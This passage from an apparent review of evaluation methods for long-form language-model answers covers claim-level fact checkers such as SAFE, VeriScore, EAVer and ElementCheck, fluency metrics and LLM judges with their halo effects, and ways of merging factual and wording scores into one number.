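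R_K counts supported claims regardless of which ones they are, so it also differs from recall against a list. If a question about car engines were answered with 32 true statements about the history of Detroit, the answer would have full recall at K = 32 but a claim-recall score of zero. F1@K can therefore show that an answer is too short, but not that it leaves out something essential.

### Cutting the cost of checking

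Checking every claim separately takes many searches. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that do this, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the checker. SAFE used 94 searches and 125 model calls per answer, and VeriScore used 34 searches and 45 calls. Many of the searches overlap, since searches for ten claims about one person can return the same web page ten times.

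VeriFastScore, from 2025, searches once per sentence and then uses a single trained model to extract and judge all the claims. FaStFact, also from 2025, relies on the checking model's own knowledge where it can and needed fewer than five retrieval calls per answer. This saving reduced its coverage. With GPT-4o-mini, FaStFact reached a verdict on only 44% of the sentences in Wang and colleagues' tests, although this rose to 86% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

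Zheng and colleagues trained a model, EAVer, to decide when to search. It lists the claims, groups those about the same person or thing, and rates its confidence in each. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it judges those claims without searching. Otherwise it searches for the group, writes a short note on what it found, and uses that note to judge every claim in the group.

To train EAVer, Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, a large Anthropic model, the correct labels and had it write 1,447 worked examples. Before training, the underlying model, Qwen3-8B, accepted 90% of the unsupported claims in FaStFact-Bench. The table compares EAVer with other checkers on the same human labels. One of them, FIRE, keeps searching until it can decide on a claim. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding supported claims and one for finding unsupported ones.

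| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |

(The search counts are averages over this collection and a second one.)

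EAVer is the most accurate and uses about a fifth as many searches as VeriFastScore, but it still accepts more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher macro-F1 than all five older methods without looking anything up. Most of the facts were presumably in its training data, so this advantage should shrink for recent events or obscure people.

The older methods may also be at a disadvantage because many of their verdicts could not be scored. Zheng and colleagues could score a verdict only if the claim was worded like one the annotators had extracted, and FActScore and FIRE split answers very differently from the annotators.

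### Context that gets lost in the splitting

Splitting a sentence into claims can change its meaning. If an answer reports a rumour that the lighthouse keeper started a fire, a careless split turns it into "The lighthouse keeper started a fire." The checker will then mark a true sentence as false. Keeping every detail in the claim avoids this, but then one wrong detail can make the whole claim unsupported. Liu and colleagues give the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." VeriScore treats this as one claim, so it would be unsupported if only the year were wrong.

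TriQua stores the core statement, that France has 64.5 million people, and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate details. The checker receives all three together, but each counts as one unit in the score, so an answer with the wrong year loses one of the three units.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 157 ChatGPT biographies from the FActScore study, comparing each automatic score with the one based on human labels. With a large Qwen model as checker, the average error was 0.082 for TriQua and 0.090 for VeriScore. Across five checkers, TriQua reduced the error by 4% to 10%. Without partial credit, TriQua's error rose to 0.092, so partial credit seems to account for the whole gain. The improvement is small, and partial credit won't suit every reader. Someone who asked specifically about 2026 might not consider an answer with the wrong year two-thirds right.

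ElementCheck, by contrast, leaves most sentences whole. It lists the people, places and things in a sentence and links any two that the sentence connects by a checkable fact. If the links form a single compact network, it checks the sentence as a whole. If the network is disconnected or contains a long chain, it checks each link separately, rewrites the undecided parts as new claims and searches again.

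With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck did about as well as SAFE on Wang and colleagues' combined measure of accuracy and coverage (52.4 against 51.6), and it used 21 searches per answer instead of 94. On 2,468 sentences judged by both ElementCheck and VeriScore, the two methods were equally good at separating supported from unsupported sentences, but ElementCheck was better at distinguishing sentences the evidence contradicts from those it neither supports nor contradicts. ElementCheck is therefore better than VeriScore mainly because it covers more sentences at a lower cost. The tests also scored whole sentences, which suits ElementCheck because it works on sentences.

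The second search matters more than the amount of evidence. A version of ElementCheck that used ten search results to judge each sentence caught 16% of the unsupported sentences. With twenty results it caught 11%, perhaps because the extra text was mostly noise. With ten results followed by a targeted second search, it caught 52%.

It may be better not to split short statements. Liu and colleagues gave a large Qwen model claims together with the relevant evidence. Judging each claim directly gave an F1 of 86.2, compared with 85.9 for TriQua and 83.6 for VeriScore. Because the evidence was already provided, this test didn't measure whether splitting helps with the search.

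### Trivial, repeated and off-topic claims

A claim can be well supported and still be useless to the reader. In a reproducibility study, Amatya and colleagues retrained five systems that their developers had presented as more factual and scored the answers with VeriScore. One system, asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and consider the climate and the soil. This answer scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure very close to factual precision.

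Among the systems that wrote at length, between 36% and 46% of the biographies contained at least one supported claim that was irrelevant to the request. When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to filter out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general instructions. The true effect is probably smaller, because human annotators agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals.

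In the FActScore study's human labels, irrelevant facts counted against the system, and SAFE included a relevance check. VeriScore dropped relevance checking to avoid losing good claims, so filler can raise a system's score.

Repetition also raises scores. VeriScore gave one biography credit for the claim that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers "was a community leader" and again for the claim that she "was an community leader". In another biography, it counted bare song titles as supported claims. TriQua counts repeated units only once, which slightly reduced its average error relative to human scores, from 0.085 to 0.082.

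### Claims without evidence

A scorer can either penalize unverifiable statements or ignore them, and both choices have drawbacks. FActScore counts them as unsupported, so an answer can lose points for including opinions. Of 30 unsupported facts from Perplexity that Min and colleagues examined, five were subjective, such as a journalist's praise for the actor Chadwick Boseman that Perplexity had copied from Wikipedia. VeriScore leaves such statements out, so it doesn't penalize an answer for being vague.

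If an answer contains no verifiable claims, its precision is 0/0. Amatya and colleagues give such answers a precision of zero. One of their systems, which tended to answer in a single word, averaged 0.10 under this rule. Excluding the answers without verifiable claims raised its average to 0.78.

A search can also fail to find support for a verifiable claim that is true. Of the same 30 facts, Wikipedia directly contradicted 13, while another 7 were absent from the relevant pages. One of these 7 was that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, which neither her page nor the film's mentions. Absence from Wikipedia is reasonable evidence that a famous person did not win a major award, but weak evidence that someone did not play a minor film role.

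Studies disagree on how much the source matters. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE and found very little effect. Across answers, the two versions' counts of supported claims correlated at 0.93 and their counts of unsupported claims at 0.82. But when Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search, precision fell by about twenty points for every system that wrote at length, and the ranking of systems changed. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

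The two findings can be reconciled. Amatya and colleagues searched only the article about the person, whereas FactAlign searched all of Wikipedia. A correlation can also stay high while every score drops, especially when long answers have more claims of both kinds whichever source is used. Scores based on different sources are therefore not interchangeable, even if they are highly correlated.

Sources may also contradict one another, although FActScore assumes they don't. FactReasoner, which Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) use in *FACTCORRECTOR* to find errors in answers, works with probabilities. Every claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true. Passages that support the claim raise the probability and passages that contradict it lower it, with more weight for reliable sources. The calculation also includes agreement and conflict among the passages. A claim that ends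 above 0.5 counts as true, one below 0.5 as false, and one that stays at exactly 0.5, for lack of relevant evidence, as unverified. This at least separates claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that have no relevant evidence, which a two-way label merges.

### True claims that mislead together

None of these improvements helps when each claim is true but the answer as a whole gives a false impression. Min and colleagues show an accurate short biography of Mary I of England as an example. It tells how her father removed her from the line of succession and ends with her humiliation at being declared illegitimate, but never explains how she became queen.

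Deliberately selected facts can mislead readers even when each fact is true. Suppose an answer states that Port Ellery's lighthouse opened in 1871 and that three ships sank nearby the following year. Both statements may be true, and together they suggest that the lighthouse failed. If thirty ships sank there the year before it opened, that suggestion is badly wrong, but a program that checks claims one at a time would find nothing false. Min and colleagues warn that FActScore may not suit text with intentional or implicit deception.

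This omission doesn't lower the answer's precision, however good the checker, because precision covers only the claims the answer makes. Scoring against a list of required points could catch it if the list's writers had included the earlier shipwrecks.

### How repeatable the scores are

Amatya and colleagues also scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, which produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. In a separate test with SAFE, two evaluations of one model on 64 prompts differed by 1.5 points of F1@100. They were trying to reproduce a 2.7-point improvement in that test, so they had to compare systems answer by answer, in the same session, to confirm it.

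The retrained systems differed even less on the common test. Apart from a side effect of one-word answers, the only significant long-form gain over the original model was 0.017 in F1@K, after filtering for relevance. That gain disappeared when K went from 20 to 23. Changing K, the evidence source or the judge model affected the scores more than any of the five training methods did.

Two of the researchers independently judged 300 claims to check VeriScore's labels, and both considered 24 of the 300 not to be claims. VeriScore's labels matched one researcher's on 80% of the claims and the other's on 75%, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (78%). Where the two researchers gave the same label, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. By this measure, VeriScore is too strict, and the true precision of the answers is somewhat higher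 than its scores.

The human audit seems to contradict the results of Zheng and colleagues, in which VeriScore accepted half of all unsupported claims. The audit's percentages imply that it accepted only about 6%. The models and answers were different, which may explain part of the gap. The audit also tested whether VeriScore reads its evidence correctly, since annotators judged whether the search results supported a claim and could not use their own knowledge or look further. If the search returns a page that is wrong, or one about a different person with the same name, VeriScore can read it correctly and still misjudge whether the claim is true.

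Large differences between writers are easier to detect. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) ran FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and FaStFact on summaries by people and by five recent language models. The human summaries had the higher average on all four metrics, by 0.04 to 0.13, but the top-scoring model varied by metric.

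## Scoring how the text reads

An answer can have perfect factual precision and still be ungrammatical, badly organized or twice as long as it needs to be. Scores for such faults are harder to check than factual scores, because no one can look up whether a sentence is awkward.

### Five qualities of writing

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) scores long answers on nine qualities, five of which concern wording, arrangement or focus. For each of these five, the table gives an invented example of a poor answer to the question "How does my car engine work?"

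| Quality | What it asks | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Does the text follow the rules of the language? | "The spark ignite the fuel and hot gas push down piston." |
| Fluency | Are the sentences natural and easy to read? | "By the spark is the fuel ignited, and down by the hot gas the piston is pushed." |
| Coherence | Do the sentences follow from one another? | "This turns the wheels. The hot gas pushes the piston down. A spark ignites the fuel." |
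| Conciseness | Does every sentence add something? | "A spark ignites the fuel. In other words, the fuel catches fire because of a spark, which is what ignites it." |
| Relevance | Does the text address the question? | "Karl Benz patented a petrol-driven car in 1886. It had three wheels." |

The last answer reads perfectly well, so relevance belongs with content at least as much as with wording.

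Researchers define the other boundaries of fluency differently. Jahan and colleagues define fluency as how clearly an answer communicates. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) limits it to individual sentences but includes grammar and repetition. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also includes the flow from one sentence to the next. The disordered answer in the table would lose fluency marks under the third definition but not the second, so two scores called "fluency" may measure different things.

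### Word overlap and perplexity

ROUGE-L, the wording half of the DR score, relies on the assumption that text resembling a human reference is probably well written. *References Matter* (2025), a study of summaries, tested that assumption by scoring people's summaries against other people's summaries of the same document. Average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 out of 100 on the three collections. On two of them, ROUGE and similar metrics correlated weakly or not at all with human ratings of individual summaries, including fluency ratings.

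Perplexity needs no reference. It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, which reads the text word by word and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of N words:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

If a language model assigns the words in a three-word text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the text's perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Garbled text is hard to predict and has high perplexity, so developers usually treat a low value as a sign of fluency.

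However, dull text is also easy to predict, and repetitive text is even easier. Suppose a model gives each word of a ten-word sentence a probability of 1/40, so the sentence has a perplexity of 40. If the answer then repeats the sentence four more times, and the model gives each repeated word a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the whole text falls to 2.3.

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) ran into this problem with real text in *Steering Without Breaking*. They steered four language models by altering the models' internal activations to push the output towards a sentiment, topic or style. For three models, perplexity largely agreed with fluency scores from an LLM judge (correlations of −0.77 to −0.88, negative because low perplexity should mean high fluency). For the fourth, LLaDA, the correlation was +0.21, because strong steering made it repeat itself. When they steered LLaDA towards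 several attributes at constant strength, its average fluency fell from 3.56 to 2.20 out of 5, while its perplexity improved from 7.1 to 5.3.

A count of distinct word pairs, which penalizes repetition, tracked LLaDA's fluency scores very closely (0.93) but had no relation to those of MDLM, another of the models. Either statistic can therefore fail when a model's text has flaws that the statistic doesn't detect.

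### MAUVE: comparing whole collections

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares a whole collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, and a clustering program groups similar texts. MAUVE then compares the share of the human texts that falls in each group with the share of the generated texts that does.

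To compare the two distributions, it mixes them as R = λP + (1 − λ)Q and calculates how far P and Q each diverge from R. As λ goes from 0 to 1, these two divergences, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, trace a curve. The score is the area under the curve, which is close to 1 if the generated texts fall into the same groups as the human ones in about the same proportions.

A single answer falls into one group and leaves the others empty, however well it reads. MAUVE therefore can't score individual answers or identify the ones that read badly.

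Gao and colleagues measured fluency with MAUVE in ALCE, their benchmark for answers with citations, on both ASQA and ELI5. They found MAUVE sensitive to length and style, since a collection of short answers can differ from a collection of long ones even if both are fluent. So they cut generated and human answers to 100 words before comparing them, and treated the result mainly as a sanity check. A very low score suggests that something is wrong with a system's output, but a small difference between two systems may only reflect their usual answer lengths.

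### Grammar checkers and trained evaluators

Grammar checkers work on single answers. Jahan and colleagues used LanguageTool, which compares text with a large set of hand-written rules and flags matches such as a singular subject with a plural verb. Its results are repeatable, and a developer can see which rule each sentence broke. But it checks for errors within sentences, so it flags little in the disordered or padded answer about engines.

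Jahan and colleagues measured conciseness by lexical density, the share of words that carry content, as opposed to words like "the" and "of". This penalizes some kinds of filler but misses plain repetition, because an answer pasted in twice has the same lexical density as the original.

A trained evaluator learns from examples of good and bad text. UniEval (Zhong et al., 2022) turns each quality into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a paragraph is fluent. Its developers made bad examples by damaging good text, for instance by repeating, deleting or shuffling words. The score is the probability the model gives to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". One model can score several qualities this way. However, the artificial damage may not resemble the errors of current systems, which rarely drop words at random.

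### Prompted judges

G-Eval, which Yang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no such training. A large language model first writes a list of steps for judging a quality such as fluency. Given those steps and a definition of the quality, it then scores the text from 1 to 3 for fluency or from 1 to 5 for coherence.

Since models tend to give many texts the same whole number, G-Eval weights each possible score by its probability:

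score = Σᵢ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

If the model gives a 60% probability to 3, 30% to 2 and 10% to 1, the fluency score is 2.5. Two texts that would both have received a 3 can then get different scores.

Jahan and colleagues used G-Eval to score fluency, coherence and relevance. In the model they fitted to predict which of two answers people preferred, coherence had the most weight, while fluency and grammar had little.

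A prompted model's ratings can agree slightly better with experts' when it analyses the text before scoring it. Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rate summaries that experts had already rated. Its fluency scores correlated with the experts' at 0.36 when it gave only a number and at 0.41 when it analysed the text first. But its scores for different qualities resembled one another far more than the experts' did, and some of its written explanations referred to qualities that weren't in the prompt.

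### A prompt that rules out everything else

Anand and colleagues tried to prevent this in a fluency prompt from May 2026. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, two texts and told it to judge only whether each was grammatical, coherent and natural to read. The prompt tells the judge to ignore truth, relevance, length, creativity and tone, and spells out what this means in doubtful cases:

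- A false sentence can be fully fluent if it reads smoothly.
- Casual or simple prose can earn full marks, as can dense technical prose.
- Headings and lists are acceptable, but stray symbols and corrupted formatting count against a text.
- An abrupt ending doesn't lower the score by itself.

The five-point scale is based on how much effort the text takes to read. A text with a few small slips should still get a 4, while a 3 requires problems that make the reader slow down or reread. The judge writes a short assessment of each text and compares them before giving the scores and naming a winner or a tie. Anand and colleagues had the judge evaluate every pair in both orders, in case it favoured whichever text came first.

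The texts were continuations of essays, stories, news articles and similar writing, not answers to questions. Some came from base models, which have learned only to continue text, and others came from versions that developers had trained further as helpful assistants. A third group came from assistant models that Anand and colleagues had altered to sound less like AI.

The judge evidently distinguished fluency from relevance. When prompted separately about relevance, it gave the altered models a 95% win rate against the base models, counting ties as half a win. Their win rate on fluency was only 66%.

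One of the researchers also rated 60 pairs without knowing which model had written which text. These ratings agreed in direction with the judge's in all six comparisons, but with more ties and generally smaller gaps. For example, the fluency gap between assistant and base models was 0.86 points for the human rater and 1.69 for the judge. This supports the judge's ranking of the three groups, but it can't show whether the judge ignored false statements, because no pair differed only in truth.

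### Changing only the facts or only the wording

Hu and colleagues built such a test by taking 1,000 good texts, such as summaries of conversations, and having GPT-4 make 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage a single quality. In one example, a summary says that Josh wants a tablet and can get a Samsung more cheaply. The edited version says that Apple is the best brand and that Josh should avoid Samsung. It contradicts the conversation but reads just as smoothly.

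The table shows how far GPT-3.5's scores fell after some of these edits. Non-contradiction is the score for agreement with the source.

| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Inverted word order | 1.30 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Repeated phrases | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Unsupported details added | 0.27 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
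| Facts that contradict the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 |

Contradicting the source lowered the fluency score almost as much as misspelling words did. Coherence scores fell by 2.91 for a wrong fact but by only 0.15 when the sentences were in the wrong order. Repeated phrases barely lowered fluency, although the prompt's definition of fluency mentioned duplication. The human annotators also overlooked repetition, but they recognized that disorder should lower coherence.

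Unsupported details had little effect on the fluency score, perhaps because the judge saw nothing in the source that contradicted them. When a long answer has no source, the score may therefore fall only for errors the judge recognizes, such as a false claim about a famous event but not one about an obscure lighthouse.

Telling the judge to rely only on the given definition helped only slightly and inconsistently. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the right scores, but worse at keeping the others unchanged. People separated the qualities much better. Given detailed definitions, they agreed with the researchers 94.4% of the time about which qualities an edit should affect.

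Newer versions of these judges seem to resist changes of wording fairly well when the question is about content. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. At matched settings, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits that changed only the wording, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that altered the claim itself, such as changing "may improve" to "improves". The first result is weak evidence of good judgment on its own, because a judge that never changed its verdict would score 100% on that test.

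Interrupted flow can also affect whether LLM judges rate an answer as correct. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) inserted true statements into the reasoning that accompanied an answer, interrupting the flow without changing the answer. Almost all the judges then became more likely to call the answer incorrect. The statements' irrelevance may have contributed, so fluency probably isn't the whole explanation. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) similarly reports that judges mistake clear organization for completeness.

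Psychologists call this kind of leakage a halo effect when a person's overall impression affects their separate ratings. One remedy is to ask about each quality in its own prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this in its main tests. *Style Over Substance* (2023) found that GPT-4 judged factual accuracy better this way than when it scored all qualities together, even when told to score them independently. But separate prompts don't fully remove the effect. In Hu and colleagues' test, fluency scores still fell when the text contained false facts, even when the prompt defined fluency in detail.

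It may also be unfair to expect a program to score each trait completely separately. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 judges with human raters on two sets of student essays. The judges' scores for different traits did influence one another, but no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters on either set. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise found that people rating chatbot answers often confused one criterion with another, such as correctness with depth.

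### How well people agree on fluency

Zhou and colleagues checked their fluency judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 texts from the four steered models. Two of the researchers independently marked whether they accepted each of the judge's scores. They agreed 66% of the time on fluency, modestly above the 55% or so expected by chance (kappa 0.24), and 95% of the time on whether a text was about sports.

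After the two researchers settled their differences by discussion, the judge's fluency scores matched the human verdict on 73% of the texts. Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. People accepted only 55% of the judge's 3s, but at least 78% of its highest and lowest scores. Such a judge can separate broken text from good text, but a difference between a 3 and a 4 doesn't mean much.

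These figures may overstate agreement with the judge, because both researchers saw its score before giving their opinion. Someone who would have chosen a 4 might well accept a 3. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a stricter method, in which the researchers scored 1,200 generated continuations from 0 to 2 using the same instructions as the judge. They considered the agreement on fluency sufficient, though a three-point scale makes agreement easier.

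*DiscoX* (2025) reports a much higher figure. Language experts checked 250 fluency verdicts by five models on translations and found 95.2% of them correct. But the experts were checking whether the models had identified the type and severity of particular errors, and it is easier to agree that a sentence contains a serious word-order mistake than that a whole text deserves a score of 3. This suggests that judges may be more dependable when asked to list specific faults than when asked for an overall impression.

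### Does fluency still need a score?

Some researchers think current models write well enough to make fluency scores unnecessary. Gao and colleagues leaned this way in 2023, when they used MAUVE only as a sanity check, and in LFQA-E, a later benchmark for long answers, judges consider only content. *References Matter* provides some support for this view. Three graduate students rated summaries by people and by four language models without knowing who had written them. The models' average fluency scores ranged from 4.68 to 4.82 out of 5, and the people's average was 4.70. With averages this close, even a perfect fluency metric could hardly rank the systems.

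The opposing view is that the problem now lies in coherence, padding and clarity. The large weight of coherence in Jahan and colleagues' results fits this view. The summaries fit it less well, because their coherence ratings were also high, from 4.42 to 4.75 for the models and 4.54 for people. But high ratings for short summaries are weak evidence about long answers. The human summaries averaged only about 50 words, and an answer of several hundred words has far more room to become disorganized or repetitive.

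The available judges are poorly suited to measuring coherence. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 of them on several tasks. The best one matched the correct coherence grade 45.2% of the time, while a judge that always answered "4" would have matched it 34.8% of the time. Only six passed the benchmark's modest threshold of 40%. On factuality, 21 passed a threshold of 75%, although that task was easier, since always giving the same answer would have been right 50% of the time.

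Fluency can still fall sharply when developers modify a model. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, steering the model DREAM towards several attributes at once cut its average fluency from 3.75 to 1.34. A minimum fluency requirement would catch such a failure without ranking systems on the difference between a 4.7 and a 4.8.

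## Merging the scores into one

Researchers can use a fluency score alongside a factual one by setting a minimum standard for fluency. Many prefer to merge the two scores into a single number, and the rule they choose determines how far fluency can make up for missing facts.

### Four averages of the same scores

The DR score is the geometric mean of ROUGE-L and Disambig-F1. The table applies that rule and three others to the six kinds of answer in the human study by Stelmakh and colleagues. The harmonic mean of two scores a and b is 2ab/(a + b), the same formula as F1, and the minimum is the lower of the two. (These ROUGE-L values are the higher of the two published sets, so some differ from those given earlier.)

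| Answers | ROUGE-L | Disambig-F1 | Arithmetic | Geometric (DR) | Harmonic | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 from memory | 33.5 | 7.4 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 7.4 |
| Top JPR passage | 30.5 | 25.8 | 28.2 | 28.1 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| T5 with one passage | 40.3 | 21.2 | 30.8 | 29.2 | 27.8 | 21.2 |
| T5 with five passages | 43.0 | 26.4 | 34.7 | 33.7 | 32.7 | 26.4 |
| People without the list | 45.8 | 39.0 | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.1 | 39.0 |
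| People with the list | 49.4 | 77.4 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 49.4 |

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are nearly equal when the two scores are close, and differ more when the scores are far apart, as they are for T5 answering from memory. The choice of combining rule can also change the ranking. T5 with one passage scores higher than the unedited JPR passage on the arithmetic and geometric means, but lower on the harmonic mean and the minimum.

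Each rule weighs facts against wording differently. With the arithmetic mean, one point of Disambig-F1 is always worth one point of ROUGE-L. With the geometric mean, the value of a point of Disambig-F1 for small changes is the ratio of ROUGE-L to Disambig-F1, so for T5 answering from memory it is worth about 4.5 points of ROUGE-L. The harmonic mean squares that ratio, so the same point is worth about 20. With the minimum, raising T5's ROUGE-L has no effect, because its Disambig-F1 is the lower score.

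However, these rules all give more weight to whichever score is lower, whether it measures facts or wording. For people given the list, the lower score is ROUGE-L, which measures wording. One point of ROUGE-L therefore raises their geometric mean as much as 1.6 points of Disambig-F1, which measures facts. Their minimum depends only on ROUGE-L, and would still be 49.4 if their Disambig-F1 fell from 77.4 to 50.

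*VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated long videos, uses the geometric mean as a compromise between the minimum and the arithmetic mean. A weak score lowers the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean, but unlike the minimum, the geometric mean also rises when the other scores improve. A single zero would make the whole score zero, so VAHBench raises very low scores to a small fixed floor, though this means that all scores below the floor count the same.

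DR averages each score across a system's answers before taking the geometric mean, so it penalises a system that is unbalanced overall but not one whose individual answers are unbalanced in opposite directions. Suppose half of a system's answers score 80 for facts and 20 for wording, and the other half score 20 and 80. The system averages 50 on both, so its DR is 50, although none of its answers is good in both respects. Taking the geometric mean of each answer first and then averaging would give 40.

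For ranking finished systems, the choice of mean may not matter much. *ATLAS* (2026), a long-document benchmark, merges three scores for each of 26 models by the harmonic mean. Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean left the ranking almost unchanged (rank correlations of at least 0.995), and no model moved more than three places. The choice still greatly affects the merged score of an unbalanced model, since scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54.

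### Equal weights with unequal effects

DR gives its two halves equal weight on paper, as its logarithm shows:

ln DR = ½ ln(ROUGE-L) + ½ ln(Disambig-F1)

But a component score that varies little can have only a small effect on the ranking. Across the six kinds of answer in the table, the highest ROUGE-L is 1.6 times the lowest, while the highest Disambig-F1 is 10.5 times the lowest.

By a calculation from the published figures, Disambig-F1 accounts for 84% of the variation in DR and ROUGE-L for 16%. Each share is the covariance between ln DR and the component's term in its formula, divided by the variance of ln DR. With an arithmetic mean the shares would be 79% and 21%, so the geometric mean isn't the main reason for the imbalance.

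How much each score contributes to the variation in DR also depends on which systems are compared. Among the three machine answers that use retrieved passages, Disambig-F1 ranges only from 21.2 to 26.4, while ROUGE-L ranges from 30.5 to 43.0 and accounts for about 75% of the variation. DR therefore mostly measures wording when developers compare retrieval systems, which is how they usually use it, although it mostly measures factual correctness when it is used to compare people with T5.

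*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports shares of this kind for the total energy that models use on seven sets of tasks. With a simple sum, one coding benchmark accounted for 27% to 36% of the variation and an instruction-following benchmark for 3% to 7%. With the geometric mean, every component's share was between 9% and 20%, much closer to an equal seventh. The geometric mean helped because it removes differences of scale, so doubling all the values of one component leaves the ranking unchanged. It can't remove differences in relative spread, which make the halves of DR so unequal.

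### Thresholds and checklists

A threshold gives facts explicit priority. For example, a developer could reject systems with a Disambig-F1 below 20 and rank the rest by ROUGE-L. T5 from memory would fail, and T5 with one passage would beat the JPR passage by 40.3 to 30.5. With the threshold at 25, T5 with one passage would fail too. Good wording can't compensate for missing facts under this method, but a small error in the factual score can determine whether a system is rejected.

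*KoBLEX* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) leaves the merging to an LLM judge, which rates answers to Korean legal questions from 1 to 10. Under its prompt, the judge must "heavily penalize" answers that reach a different legal conclusion or contradict the relevant provisions. This also gives priority to factual correctness, but readers can't tell how many points an answer loses for a wrong conclusion.

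Weighted checklists make the prices visible. Each question has its own list of criteria, each with a weight w, and a judge marks each one as met (s = 1) or not met (s = 0):

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose someone asks about a burning smell from a car engine. The checklist gives 5 points for a warning to stop driving and 1 point for each of ten minor tips. An answer with all the tips but no warning scores 10/15, or 67%, while an answer with only the warning scores 33%. Doubling the warning's weight to 10 makes the scores equal. The warning-only answer scores higher only if the weight is above 10, and a longer list of tips would require a higher weight.

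### Weights learned from human choices

Jahan and colleagues estimated weights from people's choices instead of setting them by hand. Their collection, LFQA-HP-1M, which appeared in February 2026, contains 1.3 million pairs of answers to about 300,000 questions, each marked with the answer people preferred. The pairs come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots, and from an earlier set of comparisons by experts and non-experts. In the forum pairs, the preferred answer is the one that got more votes despite being posted later. A language model removed prompts that were not long-form questions, such as requests for poems or personal advice.

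Jahan and colleagues then scored a sample of 5,074 pairs on nine features. Grammar, fluency, coherence, conciseness and relevance were measured as described earlier. VeriScore supplied factuality, prompted models judged completeness and whether the answer gave an example, and a trained classifier rated specificity. If answer A scores aⱼ on feature j and answer B scores bⱼ, logistic regression estimates the probability that people prefer A as:

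P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = Σⱼ wⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ)

The program chooses the weights wⱼ that best fit the recorded choices.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

This formula predicted the human choice in 68.3% of the test pairs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 69.4% when it was only asked to choose the better answer, and 69.8% when the prompt also defined the nine features. The paper's figures conflict on whether the test set had about 760 pairs or 1,416, but at either size a difference of one point could easily be due to chance. The transparent formula therefore did about as well as the model judges of its time, although both were wrong on nearly a third of the pairs.

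Taken literally, the weights give factuality very little influence. Jahan and colleagues rescaled most features to run from 1 to 5. If factuality entered the formula on that scale, an answer with the best possible factuality score would have only a 55% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer with the worst. The same difference in coherence would give it a 91% chance.

The weights shouldn't be taken literally, because several features come from prompted models reading the same text, and such scores tend to rise and fall together. This makes it hard to separate their effects with regression. If coherence and relevance always differed by the same amount, weights of 0.59 and −0.31 would give the same predictions as 0.28 and 0. The negative weight for relevance is therefore weak evidence that people dislike relevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that long-winded answers may score well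 on relevance and still lose.

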